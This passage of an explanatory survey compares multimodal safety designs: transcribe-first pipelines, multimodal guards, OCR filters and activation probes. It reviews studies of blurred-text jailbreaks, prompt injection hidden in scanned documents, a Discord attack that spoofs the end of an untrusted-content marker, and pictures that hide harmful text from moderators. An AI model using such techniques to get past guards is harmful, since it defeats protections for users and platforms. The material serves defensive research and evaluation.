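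Attacks through the air may also become more practical. Feng and colleagues cite recent work by Sadasivan and others, who compute noise designed to withstand the distortions of real playback and use it against audio-language models. An attacker could put such noise in a video's soundtrack, and anyone who played the video near a voice assistant would deliver the attack.

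## When does reading the text out first make a system safer?

Attacks that use blur, altered pixels or a panicked voice work only if the target model receives the original picture or recording. A system can block these attacks by giving the model only the extracted text. Models also tend to judge words more reliably than pictures, as Qu, Backes and Zhang found with unsafe concepts.

How much extraction helps depends on who receives the text. The table gives each of three designs a name.

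| Design | What the guard checks | What the target model receives | Reading gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard-only | Extracted text | The original | Anything the extractor drops or misreads |
| Side-by-side | Extracted text | The original and the text | The same, though the text may change how the model treats the original |
| Text-only | Extracted text | The same text, once approved | None, but guard and model both lack whatever the text omits |

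Most of the filters described so far are guard-only. In a text-only system, an attacker gains nothing by hiding a request from OCR, because words that OCR drops never reach the target model. The guard can still misjudge the words it receives. Extraction errors also matter to the user, because an assistant may act on a wrong word.

### Legible requests that models stop refusing

A target model can read a harmful request correctly and still not refuse it. *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak* measured this with 770 harmful prompts, each presented as a role-play. The researchers printed the prompts in 9-point type, saved them at nine resolutions from 15 to 300 dots per inch, and asked ten models to answer the questions in the pictures. They also had the models transcribe the pictures. The table gives the attack success rate for three models, with the share of characters transcribed correctly in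 brackets.

| Form of the prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-VL-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 0.0% | 12.7% | 31.4% |
| 30 dots per inch | 0.3% (53.6%) | 31.8% (69.3%) | 35.2% (58.1%) |
| 60 dots per inch | 42.9% (92.0%) | 32.5% (84.9%) | 66.0% (95.4%) |
| 90 dots per inch | 36.1% (94.5%) | 12.7% (92.2%) | 66.9% (96.5%) |
| 150 dots per inch | 0.1% (99.3%) | 4.9% (99.2%) | 37.1% (99.2%) |
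| 300 dots per inch | 0.0% (99.4%) | 2.1% (99.3%) | 35.1% (99.4%) |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no harmful answers to the typed prompts and almost none to the sharp pictures. At 60 dots per inch, it could still read 92.0% of the characters, but it gave harmful answers to 42.9% of the prompts. The effect was much weaker on some models. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave harmful answers to 47.5% of the typed prompts and 57.5% at the resolution where it did worst.

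The role-play accounts for much of these rates. When the researchers removed it, Qwen3-VL's attack success rate was 0% for typed requests, 3.1% for sharp pictures and 11.7% for medium-resolution pictures. The rates for ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6 were 0%, 3.5% and 9.2%. Lower resolution still helped the attacker with both models.

The results also differ from those of Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg at Cisco. In Cisco's tests, prompts shown as images worked much less often on Claude Sonnet 4.5 than typed ones when the font size was about 7.5 pixels, which is the size of 9-point type at 60 dots per inch. The choice of prompts probably explains much of the difference. Many of Cisco's prompts relied on computed strings that work best when typed, whereas Claude resisted all the role-play prompts in typed form. Blur seems to help an attacker most when the model would have refused the same words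 in clear text.

### Why blur might weaken refusals

To find out when a model's internal activity indicates that a request is harmful, the researchers used probes, which are simple classifiers that take this activity as input. A language model processes its input in a series of layers. The researchers recorded the activity at the last position in each layer for 120 harmful and 120 harmless typed texts. They trained one probe per layer on 80% of the texts, then applied the probes to pictures without further training.

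For sharp pictures of harmful requests, probes detected harm in the early layers. At medium resolution, activity in those layers looked more like the activity for harmless requests, and only probes in deeper layers distinguished the two. Earlier research suggested that refusal depends largely on early layers, so the signal of harm may appear too late to trigger a refusal.

The researchers' explanation, which they call "cognitive overload", is that deciphering the letters uses up capacity the model would otherwise have for judging the request. The probe results fit this explanation, but they would also fit a simpler one, in which the meaning of blurred words takes more layers to form and there is no competition for capacity. A probe also shows only that the model's activity contains a sign of harm, not that this sign affects whether the model refuses.

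One of the two rival explanations the study tested is that small pictures produce fewer visual tokens, so the model does less computation on them. The researchers padded the intermediate pictures to the size of the sharp ones, so that both had about the same number of tokens. The attack success rate barely changed for Qwen3-VL (from 67.4% to 69.4%) and fell only slightly for Doubao (from 47.1% to 42.1%). This rules out the total number of tokens as the main cause. But the padding was blank, so each letter still had as few tokens as before.

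The other rival explanation is that such pictures are unlike anything in the model's training. On a two-dimensional map of one model's internal activity, the middling pictures were mixed in with the sharp ones, while illegible pictures formed separate clusters. The researchers took this as evidence against that explanation, but the evidence is weak because reducing thousands of dimensions to two can hide relevant differences. Zhou, Peng and colleagues' explanation for shuffled images, that safety training covers fewer visual forms than the model can read, could also explain these results.

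More time to reason doesn't seem to be enough to prevent the problem. The version of Qwen3-VL-235B in the table reasons in writing before it answers, and a smaller reasoning version, Qwen3-VL-32B, reached 86.2%.

### Transcribe, judge, then answer

The study's remedy is an instruction telling the model to transcribe the text in the picture, then assess whether the transcript is harmful, and only then answer or refuse. This cut the attack success rate against Qwen3-VL at its most vulnerable resolution from 67.4% to 4%.

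The remedy worked without causing any false refusals when three models answered 300 harmless questions about text in images. Their answers also improved, with Qwen3-VL's score for matching the correct answer rising from 0.387 to 0.550 on a scale from 0 to 1. The main drawback was that the models' output roughly doubled in length. The questions were about ordinary documents, so the test provides little evidence about requests that sound dangerous but aren't, which guards most often block by mistake.

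The three steps were used together, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit came from the transcript and how much from the instruction to check for harm and refuse. In Feng, Li Liang and colleagues' audio tests, the defensive prompt also reduced successful attacks without any transcript, but it caused many false refusals. The three steps caused none, which suggests that having a definite text to judge may make the check more precise, although the two studies used very different requests.

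This is a side-by-side system in which the target model is its own extractor. The model can read blurred text that separate OCR can't. At the resolutions where the attack worked best, PaddleOCR got about a third of the characters wrong, so a company that relied on it for a guard-only check would often be checking a garbled version of the request.

The disadvantage is that the picture stays in the model's input while the model answers, so content that the transcript leaves out could still influence the answer. The study's equations describe the final answer as depending only on the transcript and the verdict, but the instruction doesn't remove the picture. The researchers present the remedy as a fix for hard-to-read text, not as general moderation for images.

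### Marking the extracted text as untrusted

For an agent, the danger is often an instruction that the user never gave. *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) tested defences against a prompt injection hidden in a scanned document about which the user had asked an ordinary question. The attacker adds a line to the image that asks the model to begin its reply with chosen words, and rewords the line until it works. The attack counted as successful only if the model used the exact tool and details the attacker wanted. The table gives the attack success rate on 100 documents.

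| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Instruction to treat text in images as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Instruction to use only tools the user asks for | 46% | 8% | 18% |
| Heavy JPEG compression | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Shrinking the image and enlarging it again | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| Filtered OCR | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| Filtered OCR with a warning | 32% | 3% | 16% |
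| Unfiltered OCR marked as untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |

In all three OCR defences, a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, extracted the text, and the target model received it alongside the image and the user's question. For filtered OCR, GPT-5-mini also left out any injection it recognised. This filtering did little to protect GPT-5.5, probably because the injection was still in the image.

Unfiltered OCR gave the target model the injection a second time, but between two notices that the text was untrusted and that the model should not follow instructions in it. This worked much better than filtered OCR on all three models. One likely reason is that the notices labeled the attacker's words as document content, which led the model to treat the same words in the image that way too. Adding a warning to filtered OCR also helped, which suggests that telling the model how to treat the words matters more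 than deleting them from the transcript. GPT-5.5 responded less to such notices, and slightly blurring the image protected it better than any of the OCR methods.

These figures are optimistic, because the researchers did not adapt the attacks to the defences. With no defence, phrases that had worked in earlier attacks succeeded only 6% of the time against both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. When the researchers adapted the attacks, making up to 1,600 attempts per document, both rates rose to 47%. The 6% for Claude with marked OCR text is therefore no lower than the rate for unadapted attacks on Claude with no defence.

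Another experiment in *Repeat-After-Me* suggests how an attacker might adapt. On the chat service Discord, the researchers simulated an AI agent that marked incoming messages as untrusted. Their message imitated the end of the untrusted section, so that the text after it would seem to come from the agent's owner. Text alone never worked on GPT-5.5, even after extensive rewording, but adding an optimised image made the attack succeed 90% of the time. An attacker could try the same imitation in a picture, and unfiltered OCR would copy it into the text marked as untrusted.

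### Answering from a caption

A text-only system avoids this problem by withholding the picture. Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Closed, Safety On*, developed a method of this kind called ECSO, which withholds the picture only when the model's first answer looks unsafe. It has four steps:

1. The vision-language model answers the user's question as usual.
2. The model judges whether its own answer is harmful. If not, the user receives that answer.
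3. Otherwise, the model describes the picture with the user's question in mind.
4. The model answers again from the question and the description, without the picture, and with a reminder to be harmless and ethical.

The method grew out of a test with 1,110 harmful typed questions, each paired with a harmless picture. Four of five models gave harmless replies only about 20% of the time with the picture, while all five did so nearly 100% of the time without it. The pictures contained no part of the request, so their presence alone seems to have weakened the models' refusals.

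ECSO raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's share of harmless replies from 48.1% to 90.3% on images containing printed harmful phrases. (The paper gives the starting average as 31.7%, but its figures for the eight categories average 48.1%, which matches its stated gain of 42.2 points.) For requests about illegal activity, the share rose from 22.7% to 96.9%.

Gou and colleagues also compared LLaVA's answers when it had only the caption with its answers when it had both the caption and the picture. Adding the picture back lowered the share of harmless replies to the harmful typed questions from 91.8% to 85.6%. The share fell further when the harmful content was in the picture itself. This supports withholding the picture, at least for LLaVA, whose refusals were easily weakened by pictures.

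Some of ECSO's benefit probably came from the reminder to be harmless. The researchers attribute to this reminder the fact that LLaVA gave harmless replies more often with ECSO than when it received the same harmful material as plain typed questions (81.9%). The method depends on the model recognising its own harmful answer and on the caption making the harm clear. In a later test with disguised requests, it reduced attack success by only 3 points.

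Across three sets of harmless questions, the five models wrongly flagged only 0% to 4.6% of their own answers, so most users would get an answer based on the picture. After a false alarm, a caption written for the question kept more of what the user needed than a general caption did. In one example, a caption that recorded the positions of two elephants led to the right answer, while the general caption did not. A system that always answered from captions would lose such details much more often.

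### Voice systems that transcribe first

According to *MTVA-Bench* (2026), commercial voice agents are usually already cascades, in which a speech recogniser passes only text to a language model. Such a system would also block the effect of the panicked voices that Qian and Li studied, because the language model never receives the tone.

*AHELM* (2025), a broad test of audio-language models, included spoken jailbreaks and compared these models with three cascades. The cascades refused almost every time, while the audio-language models' refusal rates varied widely.

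| Systems | Jailbreaks refused |
|---|---|
| Three speech recognisers, each followed by GPT-4o | 97.8% to 98.9% |
| Three GPT-4o audio models | 96.7% to 99.4% |
| Nine Gemini models | 25.0% to 53.3% |
| Two Qwen models | 46.7% and 51.1% |

The cascades may have been safer because all three used GPT-4o, rather than because they transcribed the audio first. The GPT-4o audio models refused just as often without a transcript. The researchers suggest that OpenAI may have patched its models against these jailbreaks, which other researchers had developed against GPT-4o. A test of what transcription contributes would have to put a speech recogniser in front of the language model that underlies Gemini or Qwen's audio models. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* found the same problem in tests unrelated to safety, where using different language models made cascades and audio-language models look more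 different than they were.

*VoiceBench* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2024) came closer to a fair comparison, using 520 harmful requests in synthetic speech. A cascade of Whisper and Llama-3.1-8B refused 98.1% of them. LLaMA-Omni, an audio-language model built from the same two components, refused only 11.3%, although it refused 98.5% of the same requests when they were typed. So its language model could recognise the requests as harmful, but this ability mostly didn't carry over to speech.

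Part of that gap may reflect poor comprehension. The test counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a stock phrase such as an apology, so a confused but harmless reply counted against the model. LLaMA-Omni scored 25.9% on spoken multiple-choice questions with four options, about the same as guessing.

A model that takes in sound can be trained to close the gap. Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Modality Gap*, trained speech versions of four language models and tested them on the same kind of spoken requests as training progressed. One version of Llama-3.2-3B, trained by adjusting only a small set of added weights, refused 11.2% of the requests early in training and 79.7% at the end. When they trained all the weights of the four models, the final versions refused 98.5% to 99.2%, compared with 97.3% to 98.5% for cascades built on the same models.

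Transcribing first therefore helps most when a model's safety training has not carried over well to sound. It makes a very large difference with a model like LLaMA-Omni, but a well-trained audio-language model may refuse openly harmful requests just as often without it. The tests used only such requests, in clear synthetic speech, so they don't show which design would better resist disguised ones.

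### What a text-only voice system loses

Withholding the sound makes some tasks much harder. In *AHELM*, the cascades answered only 37% to 38% of questions about music correctly, compared with 74.3% for the best audio-language model. They also detected sarcasm less accurately than the best models. But they were better than every audio-language model at identifying emotions in clips from a television comedy, apparently because the words alone were enough to identify them.

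Cascades also coped better with background noise than most audio-language models. The speech recognisers got about 5% of the words wrong, while the three GPT-4o audio models had error rates between 45% and 82%. In noisy places, a text-only system may therefore understand a caller better than one that passes the audio to the model. But *Enhancing Speech Large Language Models through Reinforced Behavior Alignment* (2025) reports that cascades do well on clean speech but lose more accuracy when speakers hesitate or when people rather than speech software voice the prompts.

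These losses could be acceptable for a telephone booking service, where callers mainly need the system to get their words right, but not for an emergency line, where a scream or a slurred voice may matter more than anything the caller says.

Even in a text-only system, the guard and the model can read a request differently if they receive different amounts of the conversation. *MTVA-Bench* notes that the software that decides when a caller has finished speaking sometimes cuts one sentence into two or three messages. A guard that checks each message alone, without the conversation history that the model receives, would then be as vulnerable to split requests as one that checks each image alone.

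## Do filters that share the model's perception do better?

A company that wants its target model to keep receiving the original image or audio can close part of the gap between what the guard and the model read by giving the guard the same file. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, a guard that accepted images blocked 99 of 100 requests presented as images, while text-only guards blocked none, but the test had no OCR step. Guards given the raw file have a smaller and less consistent advantage over text guards paired with a working extractor. Models that process images directly do very badly on images designed to fool an automated moderator but not a person.

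### How a guard learns to judge pictures and sound

In *GuardReasoner-Omni*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a guard that accepts text, images, video and audio. They gathered 181,000 samples from existing safety datasets, with labels for whether the user's request and the model's reply were harmful. Larger models received each sample with its correct labels and wrote a step-by-step explanation of the verdict. An AI judge then checked the explanations in three rounds.

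The guard started by learning to reproduce these explanations and verdicts. The researchers then had it judge the training samples several times and kept the ones it got right on some tries and wrong on others. It practised on these hard cases with reinforcement learning, which makes higher-scoring answers more likely. The score for each answer was:

reward = accuracy − length penalty

The guard earned half a point each for judging the request and the reply correctly, but nothing if its answer was in the wrong format. The length penalty applied only when both verdicts were right, so the guard could reason at length about cases it had not yet solved without losing points. With the penalty, the larger version's average answer fell from 280 to 177 tokens (words or parts of words), and accuracy hardly changed.

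*OmniGuard* used a similar method with more than 210,000 samples but no reinforcement learning. It also trained a version on the labels alone. Adding the explanations raised the F1 score by only 0.012 for images and 0.021 for audio, but they mattered more when a test combined two kinds of input. On two of three such tests, the labels-only version was less accurate than the model it started from.

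The explanations may help a human reviewer, but they are weak evidence of why the guard reached its verdict. The guard was trained on justifications that larger models wrote when they already had the right answer.

### Scores for text, images, video and audio

The table gives average F1 scores from Zhu and colleagues' tests of whether guards recognise harmful requests and other harmful inputs.

| Guard | Text | Images | Video | Audio |
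|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B, text only | 0.84 | – | – | – |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.53 | – |
| GuardReasoner-VL 7B | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.69 | – |
| Qwen3-Omni, a general model | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| GuardReasoner-Omni 7B | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.86 |

GuardReasoner-Omni has a large lead on images, but four of the five image tests come from collections that also supplied its training samples. Some of the lead may therefore come from familiarity with those collections and their labels.

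The scores behind the audio average vary widely. GuardReasoner-Omni scored almost 1.00 on two sets of spoken attacks, but so did Qwen3-Omni, which isn't a specialised guard, so those sets no longer separate strong guards from weak ones. On MuTox, a collection of toxic and harmless speech in several languages, GuardReasoner-Omni scored 0.45 and Qwen3-Omni 0.35. The larger *OmniGuard* model similarly scored 0.88 on written prompts read aloud by speech software and 0.44 on the English part of MuTox.

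The missing scores, marked by dashes in the table, matter most for choosing between designs. Zhu and colleagues report no image or audio scores for the text-only guards, though they could have run these guards on OCR output or transcripts. The reported scores help a company choose among multimodal guards, but they don't show that any of them beats an extractor followed by Qwen3Guard.

A guard that accepts images may also be much worse at judging them than at judging text. *ProGuard* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this with requests in three forms. The table gives the F1 scores.

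| Guard | Text | Text with an image | Image alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| GuardReasoner-VL 7B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| ProGuard 7B | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.74 |

*OmniGuard* notes that Llama Guard 3 Vision was designed for conversations about images, not for images alone, which probably explains the zero. The filter called every image safe in the *OmniGuard* tests. Yu and colleagues attribute the wider weakness to training data that consists mostly of text. They trained ProGuard on about 87,000 samples, split almost equally among text, images, and text with images.

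Scores from the two tables can't be combined, because the tests and perhaps the scoring differ. Llama Guard 4, for example, scored 0.63 on text in one table and 0.85 in the other. F1 also doesn't measure how many harmless uploads a guard would block, which a company needs to know before using one.

### A filter with and without its OCR stage

KidsNanny, a commercial child-safety filter, combines the two approaches. An image classifier and an object detector examine the pixels. If they find something suspicious, or if the image contains writing, OCR software extracts the words. A text-only language model then judges those words together with the names of the detected objects.

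Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues (2026), in *KidsNanny*, ran their own product on 1,054 images from a public test set of sexual content, 683 of them unsafe. The results include enough detail to work out the false alarms:

| Guard | Unsafe images caught, of 683 | Harmless images blocked, of 371 |
|---|---|---|
| KidsNanny, pixels only | 608 | 133 |
| KidsNanny with OCR and language model | 610 | 123 |
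| LlavaGuard, a vision-language guard | 567 | 91 |

The added stage caught two more unsafe images and prevented ten false alarms. It included a language model as well as OCR, so even this gain can't be credited to OCR alone. Both versions of KidsNanny blocked about a third of the harmless images. Those images came from a set of borderline sexual content, so the rate on ordinary family photographs should be far lower. In a separate check on images without people, every guard let through about 99%.

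Most of the 1,054 images had no writing, so OCR could add little. The researchers picked out 44 images in which any danger lay mainly in the words. The full KidsNanny filter caught all 25 unsafe ones, compared with 21 for Google's ShieldGemma-2 and 14 for LlavaGuard, both of which take the pixels as input. It also blocked 8 of the 19 harmless ones, while ShieldGemma-2 blocked 14 and LlavaGuard blocked 7. This suggests that extracting the text can work better than relying on a guard to read it from the picture. But the set is tiny, and the researchers ran KidsNanny on it only with OCR switched on, so the results don't show how much OCR added.

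Some of the figures for ShieldGemma-2 also contradict each other. Panchal and colleagues report that it caught 93.56% of the 683 unsafe images, which means it missed about 44. But they also report that it caught only 40% of the 155 unsafe images with both writing and visual content, which would mean 93 misses in that subset alone.

### A transcript, the sound, or both

*LALM-as-a-Judge* (Ivry and Watanabe, 2026) compared how models judge the safety of the same spoken conversations from a transcript, from the sound and from both. The researchers took 100 harmless conversations in synthetic speech and had GPT-4o rewrite one turn at a time to make it unsafe. They varied the kind of harm and used five levels of severity to produce 24,000 unsafe versions. Each judge scored every conversation's safety from 0 to 1.

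They measured how far the average score fell when a conversation became unsafe:

sensitivity = the smallest fall in average score at any of the five severity levels

A judge with a sensitivity of 0.3 lowered its score by at least 0.3 on average, even for the level that was hardest for it to detect.

With perfect transcripts, the most sensitive judge was Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model, at 0.457. None of the three audio-language models in the main test exceeded 0.280 with any kind of input. That gap may reflect differences between the language models as well as the inputs, but comparisons within a single model also favour the transcript. Adding the sound to the transcript raised Qwen2-Audio's sensitivity only from 0.229 to 0.231. Audio Flamingo 3 scored about 0.28 with the transcript, with or without the sound, and 0.154 with the sound alone.

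A real guard has to work from an imperfect transcript, and Llama lost much of its lead when it did. Its sensitivity fell to 0.282 with transcripts from the large version of Whisper, which got only 1.95% of the words in the unsafe turns wrong, and to 0.288 with transcripts from a smaller version, which got 5.27% wrong. Ivry and Watanabe suggest that a few words contain most of the evidence of harm, so a single error can remove it. A company therefore can't judge whether a speech recogniser is suitable for moderation from its average error rate. Even so, Llama with Whisper's transcripts was about as sensitive as the best audio-language model.

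The sound helped more with ranking conversations by severity. Adding it to the transcript made the judges' ordering of severity levels more reliable in seven of the eight categories of harm, with large gains for hate and deception. Sound can also compensate for a poor transcript. In another test, Gemini 2.5 Flash ordered every pair of severity levels correctly from perfect transcripts, but only 40% of pairs from Whisper's transcripts. Adding the sound to Whisper's transcripts raised this to 80%.

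The design favours filters that read transcripts, because GPT-4o put the harm in the words and speech software then read them aloud. AudioGuard's test set puts those filters at a disadvantage, because Kang and colleagues kept an unsafe recording only if moderation of its transcript had missed it. Ordinary traffic must fall somewhere between the two.

A judge that receives the sound may also ignore the speaker's emotion or delivery. In *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026) changed these while keeping the transcript fixed, then asked Gemini, GPT and open audio-language models which spoken reply was more suitable. They concluded that such judges need thorough checks before anyone relies on them. Ivry and Watanabe scrambled the words but kept the rhythm and loudness of the speech. They found that some judges still responded to the delivery,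 but this did not reliably improve their verdicts.

### Why the same file can still give two readings

A guard runs on every message, so it has to use little compute and is often much smaller than the model it protects. *OmniGuard*, for example, has versions with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Such a guard may have a weaker image encoder or a smaller input size than the target model, and so miss small text in an image.

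Video widens this gap. To test guards that accept only still images, Zhu and colleagues took 16 evenly spaced frames from each video and flagged the video if the guard flagged any of them. In a ten-minute video, that is about one frame every 40 seconds, so a message shown for five seconds has about a one-in-eight chance of appearing in a sampled frame. This method also can't detect harm that depends on the order of events, such as a demonstration whose individual steps look innocent.

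A filter that reasons less well than the target model can miss attacks, just as one that perceives less well can. GuardReasoner-VL, for example, let through most of the successful Text-DJ attacks, which spread a request across several images. Using an exact copy of the target model as the filter would remove the differences in perception, but the copy would take as much compute to run as the target model and would miss the same things.

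### Pictures that people can read and models can't

Those blind spots matter most on a platform, where the guard has to read a picture as a person would. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a test for this in *Making MLLMs Blind*. The test, SmuggleBench, has 1,700 pictures that contain harmful text. They took most from the web, generated the rest, and kept a picture only if at least two of three annotators agreed on what it said.

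Six of the nine techniques used in the pictures make the text hard for a model to read, for example by writing it in tiny letters, partly covering it or forming it from the trees of a forest. The other three leave the text legible but disguise its meaning, for example by spelling a message with the first letters of a poem's lines or hiding it in a page of unrelated writing.

On average across the nine techniques, GPT-5 passed 98.6% of the pictures as safe and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 84.5%. Four Qwen3-VL models passed between 87.7% and 91.9%, and the largest was hardly better than the smallest. The table separates the two groups of techniques. In it, a text counts as read if every character appeared somewhere in the model's response.

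| Model | Hard to read: passed as safe | Hard to read: text read | Disguised meaning: passed as safe | Disguised meaning: text read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 9.9% | 98.7% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.9% | 22.6% | 83.7% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 90.4% | 16.8% | 90.3% | 59.9% |

The models mostly failed to read the text in the first group, but in the second they often read it and passed it anyway. GPT-5 read 45.1% of the disguised messages but blocked only 1.3% of the pictures, so it must have read and passed at least 43.8% of them. The same calculation gives at least 47.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Testing the models on the same messages in plain print would show how much of this failure comes from the disguise and how much from a more permissive standard for what counts as harmful.

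The models already had instructions to transcribe any text before judging the picture. Transcribing first worked well on the blurred requests in *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak*, because the models could still read most of the letters, but it can't help with text that a model doesn't detect.

#### Attempts to fix the problem

Li and colleagues tried two remedies. They gave Qwen3-VL-235B more detailed instructions for examining a picture, and they trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on half the pictures and tested it on the other half. They measured false alarms on harmless images from the web.

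| Remedy | Harmful pictures passed, before / after | Text read, before / after | Harmless images blocked, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions | 90.4% / 83.2% | 31.1% / 32.8% | 1.5% / 4.2% |
| Training | 95.0% / 13.5% | 24.8% / 34.9% | 1.6% / 8.2% |

The instructions helped a little, but not with words formed from scenery. The model still passed 99.0% of those pictures.

After training, the model blocked 86.5% of the pictures but read only 34.9% of the texts, so it must have blocked more than half of the pictures without reading the message. Li and colleagues infer that it mostly learned what such pictures look like. If so, it might also block a landscape with a harmless greeting hidden in it, and testing it on ordinary web images wouldn't reveal that fault.

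An 8.2% false alarm rate would also be hard to accept on a large platform. Suppose users upload a million images a day and one in a thousand hides a harmful message. The trained model would catch 865 of the 1,000 harmful images and block about 82,000 harmless ones. That is roughly 95 harmless images blocked for each harmful one caught.

Newer models such as GPT-5.6 Terra still seem to have the weakness, as İncidelen and colleagues showed with shaded texts. Shrinking the images let the models read those texts, which suggests a different kind of fix.

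The consulting company Thoughtworks built a guard on that idea. Its *Seeing beyond the pixels* describes six kinds of hidden text and an adjustment that reveals each, such as shrinking and blurring the picture or removing a pattern of stripes. A small classifier guesses which kind the picture contains, software applies the matching adjustment, and a vision-language model reads the result. The guard imitates a person who steps back or squints, rather than copying a target model's perception.

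The guard correctly classified 92.1% of images with text hidden in the broad pattern of light and shade, while four vision-language models that Thoughtworks had trained on such images scored 38.3% to 58.3%. But on text with partly missing outlines, the guard scored 75.4%, lower than two of the trained models, the better of which scored 93.3%. Thoughtworks designed the adjustments by hand for the same six kinds of hidden text it tested, and acknowledges that they may fail on others.

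On SmuggleBench, GPT-5 read the text in only 0.3% of the pictures with words formed from scenery. This failure makes it a poor moderator, but would protect it as a target model because it would rarely read a harmful request written this way.

### Guards that read the model's internal activity

When the target model is the reader that matters, a guard can use the model's own internal activity. It then needs no encoder of its own, and resizing or file conversion can't give it a different input. The simplest version is a linear probe on the vector of activity from one layer. If the vector contains the numbers *h*₁ to *h*ₙ, the probe calculates:

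score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*

probability of harm = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Training on labelled harmful and harmless inputs sets the weights, *w*, and the constant, *b*. For example, if a vector has just three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), the weights are (1, 0.5, −2) and the constant is −0.2, then the score is 2 − 0.5 − 1 − 0.2 = 0.3, which gives a probability of about 57%. The guard blocks the input if the probability is above a threshold the company chooses. Thoughtworks' classifier for hidden text works in much the same way, but uses the output of an image encoder.

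Companies update their models often, so a probe is more useful if it still works after an update. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested this on text in four model families. Later training had turned the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests by up to 35 degrees, but the old probes still ranked requests about as well as before. This is plausible because a vector that turns by 35 degrees keeps about 82% of its length along the original direction.

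The same study found that a threshold set on one collection of requests did not suit another, so a company has to reset it for its own traffic. It also found that, on an independent set of requests, the probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests that sounded harmful. Ordinary guards such as GuardReasoner-VL also wrongly flag such requests.

#### From text to images

In *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak*, probes recognised harmful requests in blurred pictures only in deeper layers. A company might train a probe on typed requests, which are plentiful, and then use it on pictures. If the company chose an early layer because it worked well on text, the probe could miss harmful requests in blurred pictures.

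*Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models* (2026) provides indirect evidence that images need their own training data. Its defence changes a model's internal activity to make harmful replies less likely, using separate sets of directions for text and images. When the researchers removed the image part, the attack success rate of perturbed images on Qwen2.5-VL rose from 4.6% to 46.1%. Removing the text part raised the success rate of a mainly verbal set of jailbreaks from 6.6% to 14.3%. Probes classify internal activity instead of changing it, so the result may not apply exactly to them, but it suggests that the text part alone captures little of what image attacks do.

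A probe also depends on how the target model interprets the request. Azulay and colleagues' replaced-object attack nearly erased the activity associated with refusal in one model, so a probe that relied on that activity would be weakest when the attack was most effective. A probe that detected the dangerous object itself might do better. An attacker who has the model's weights and knows the probe could also compute a perturbation that both lowers the probe's score and weakens the model's refusal.

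Only a company with access to the target model's internal activity can install a probe. Someone who rents a closed model usually lacks that access and must rely on the provider. A probe on the target model also doesn't help a platform that needs to know what people will see.

### What each design costs

Panchal and colleagues timed four image filters on the same graphics card, one image at a time. The last column shows how many images one card could check in a day at each filter's speed.

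| Filter | Delay per image | Images per card per day |
|---|---|---|
| KidsNanny, pixels only | 11.7 ms | 7.4 million |
| KidsNanny with OCR and language model | 120 ms | 720,000 |
| ShieldGemma-2 | 1,136 ms | 76,000 |
| LlavaGuard | 4,138 ms | 21,000 |

By this measure, a platform with a million images a day would need 2 cards for the full KidsNanny filter and 48 for LlavaGuard. Processing images in batches would reduce both numbers, perhaps by different amounts. The comparison also comes from KidsNanny's developers. But the general pattern makes sense, because extraction reduces a picture to a few words before the language model runs.

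Guards that write an explanation take longer because they produce it one token at a time. At a hypothetical 50 tokens a second, GuardReasoner-Omni's average answer of 177 tokens would take about 3.5 seconds. Yu and colleagues reduced ProGuard's reasoning to an average of 52 tokens by training it with reinforcement learning alone. When they first trained the same base model on written examples of reasoning, it used 114 tokens and was not clearly better overall.

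For speech, the computing a filter needs depends on what the service already does. A transcript is much shorter than the series of vectors that an audio-language model makes from the same sound, so judging the transcript takes less computing. But making the transcript requires running a speech recogniser. A voice service that transcribes every call for its target model can reuse the transcript, whereas a service built on an audio-language model has to run a recogniser just for the filter.

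A probe adds almost nothing to the computing the target model already does. With a vector of 4,096 numbers, it needs 4,096 multiplications, while a separate guard with 7 billion parameters needs roughly 7 billion per token. But the target model has to start processing a request before the probe can classify it, so the company pays for some work on requests it then blocks.

A common way to save money is to run a cheap filter on everything and a careful one only on what looks suspicious. KidsNanny skips its slower stage when an image looks clearly safe and its OCR detects no text. If one image in ten needs the slower stage, the average delay is about 11.7 + 0.1 × 108 = 22.5 ms. But if the trees in a forest image spell out a threat, the image looks safe to a classifier and OCR may detect no text, so the image could easily skip the slower stage.
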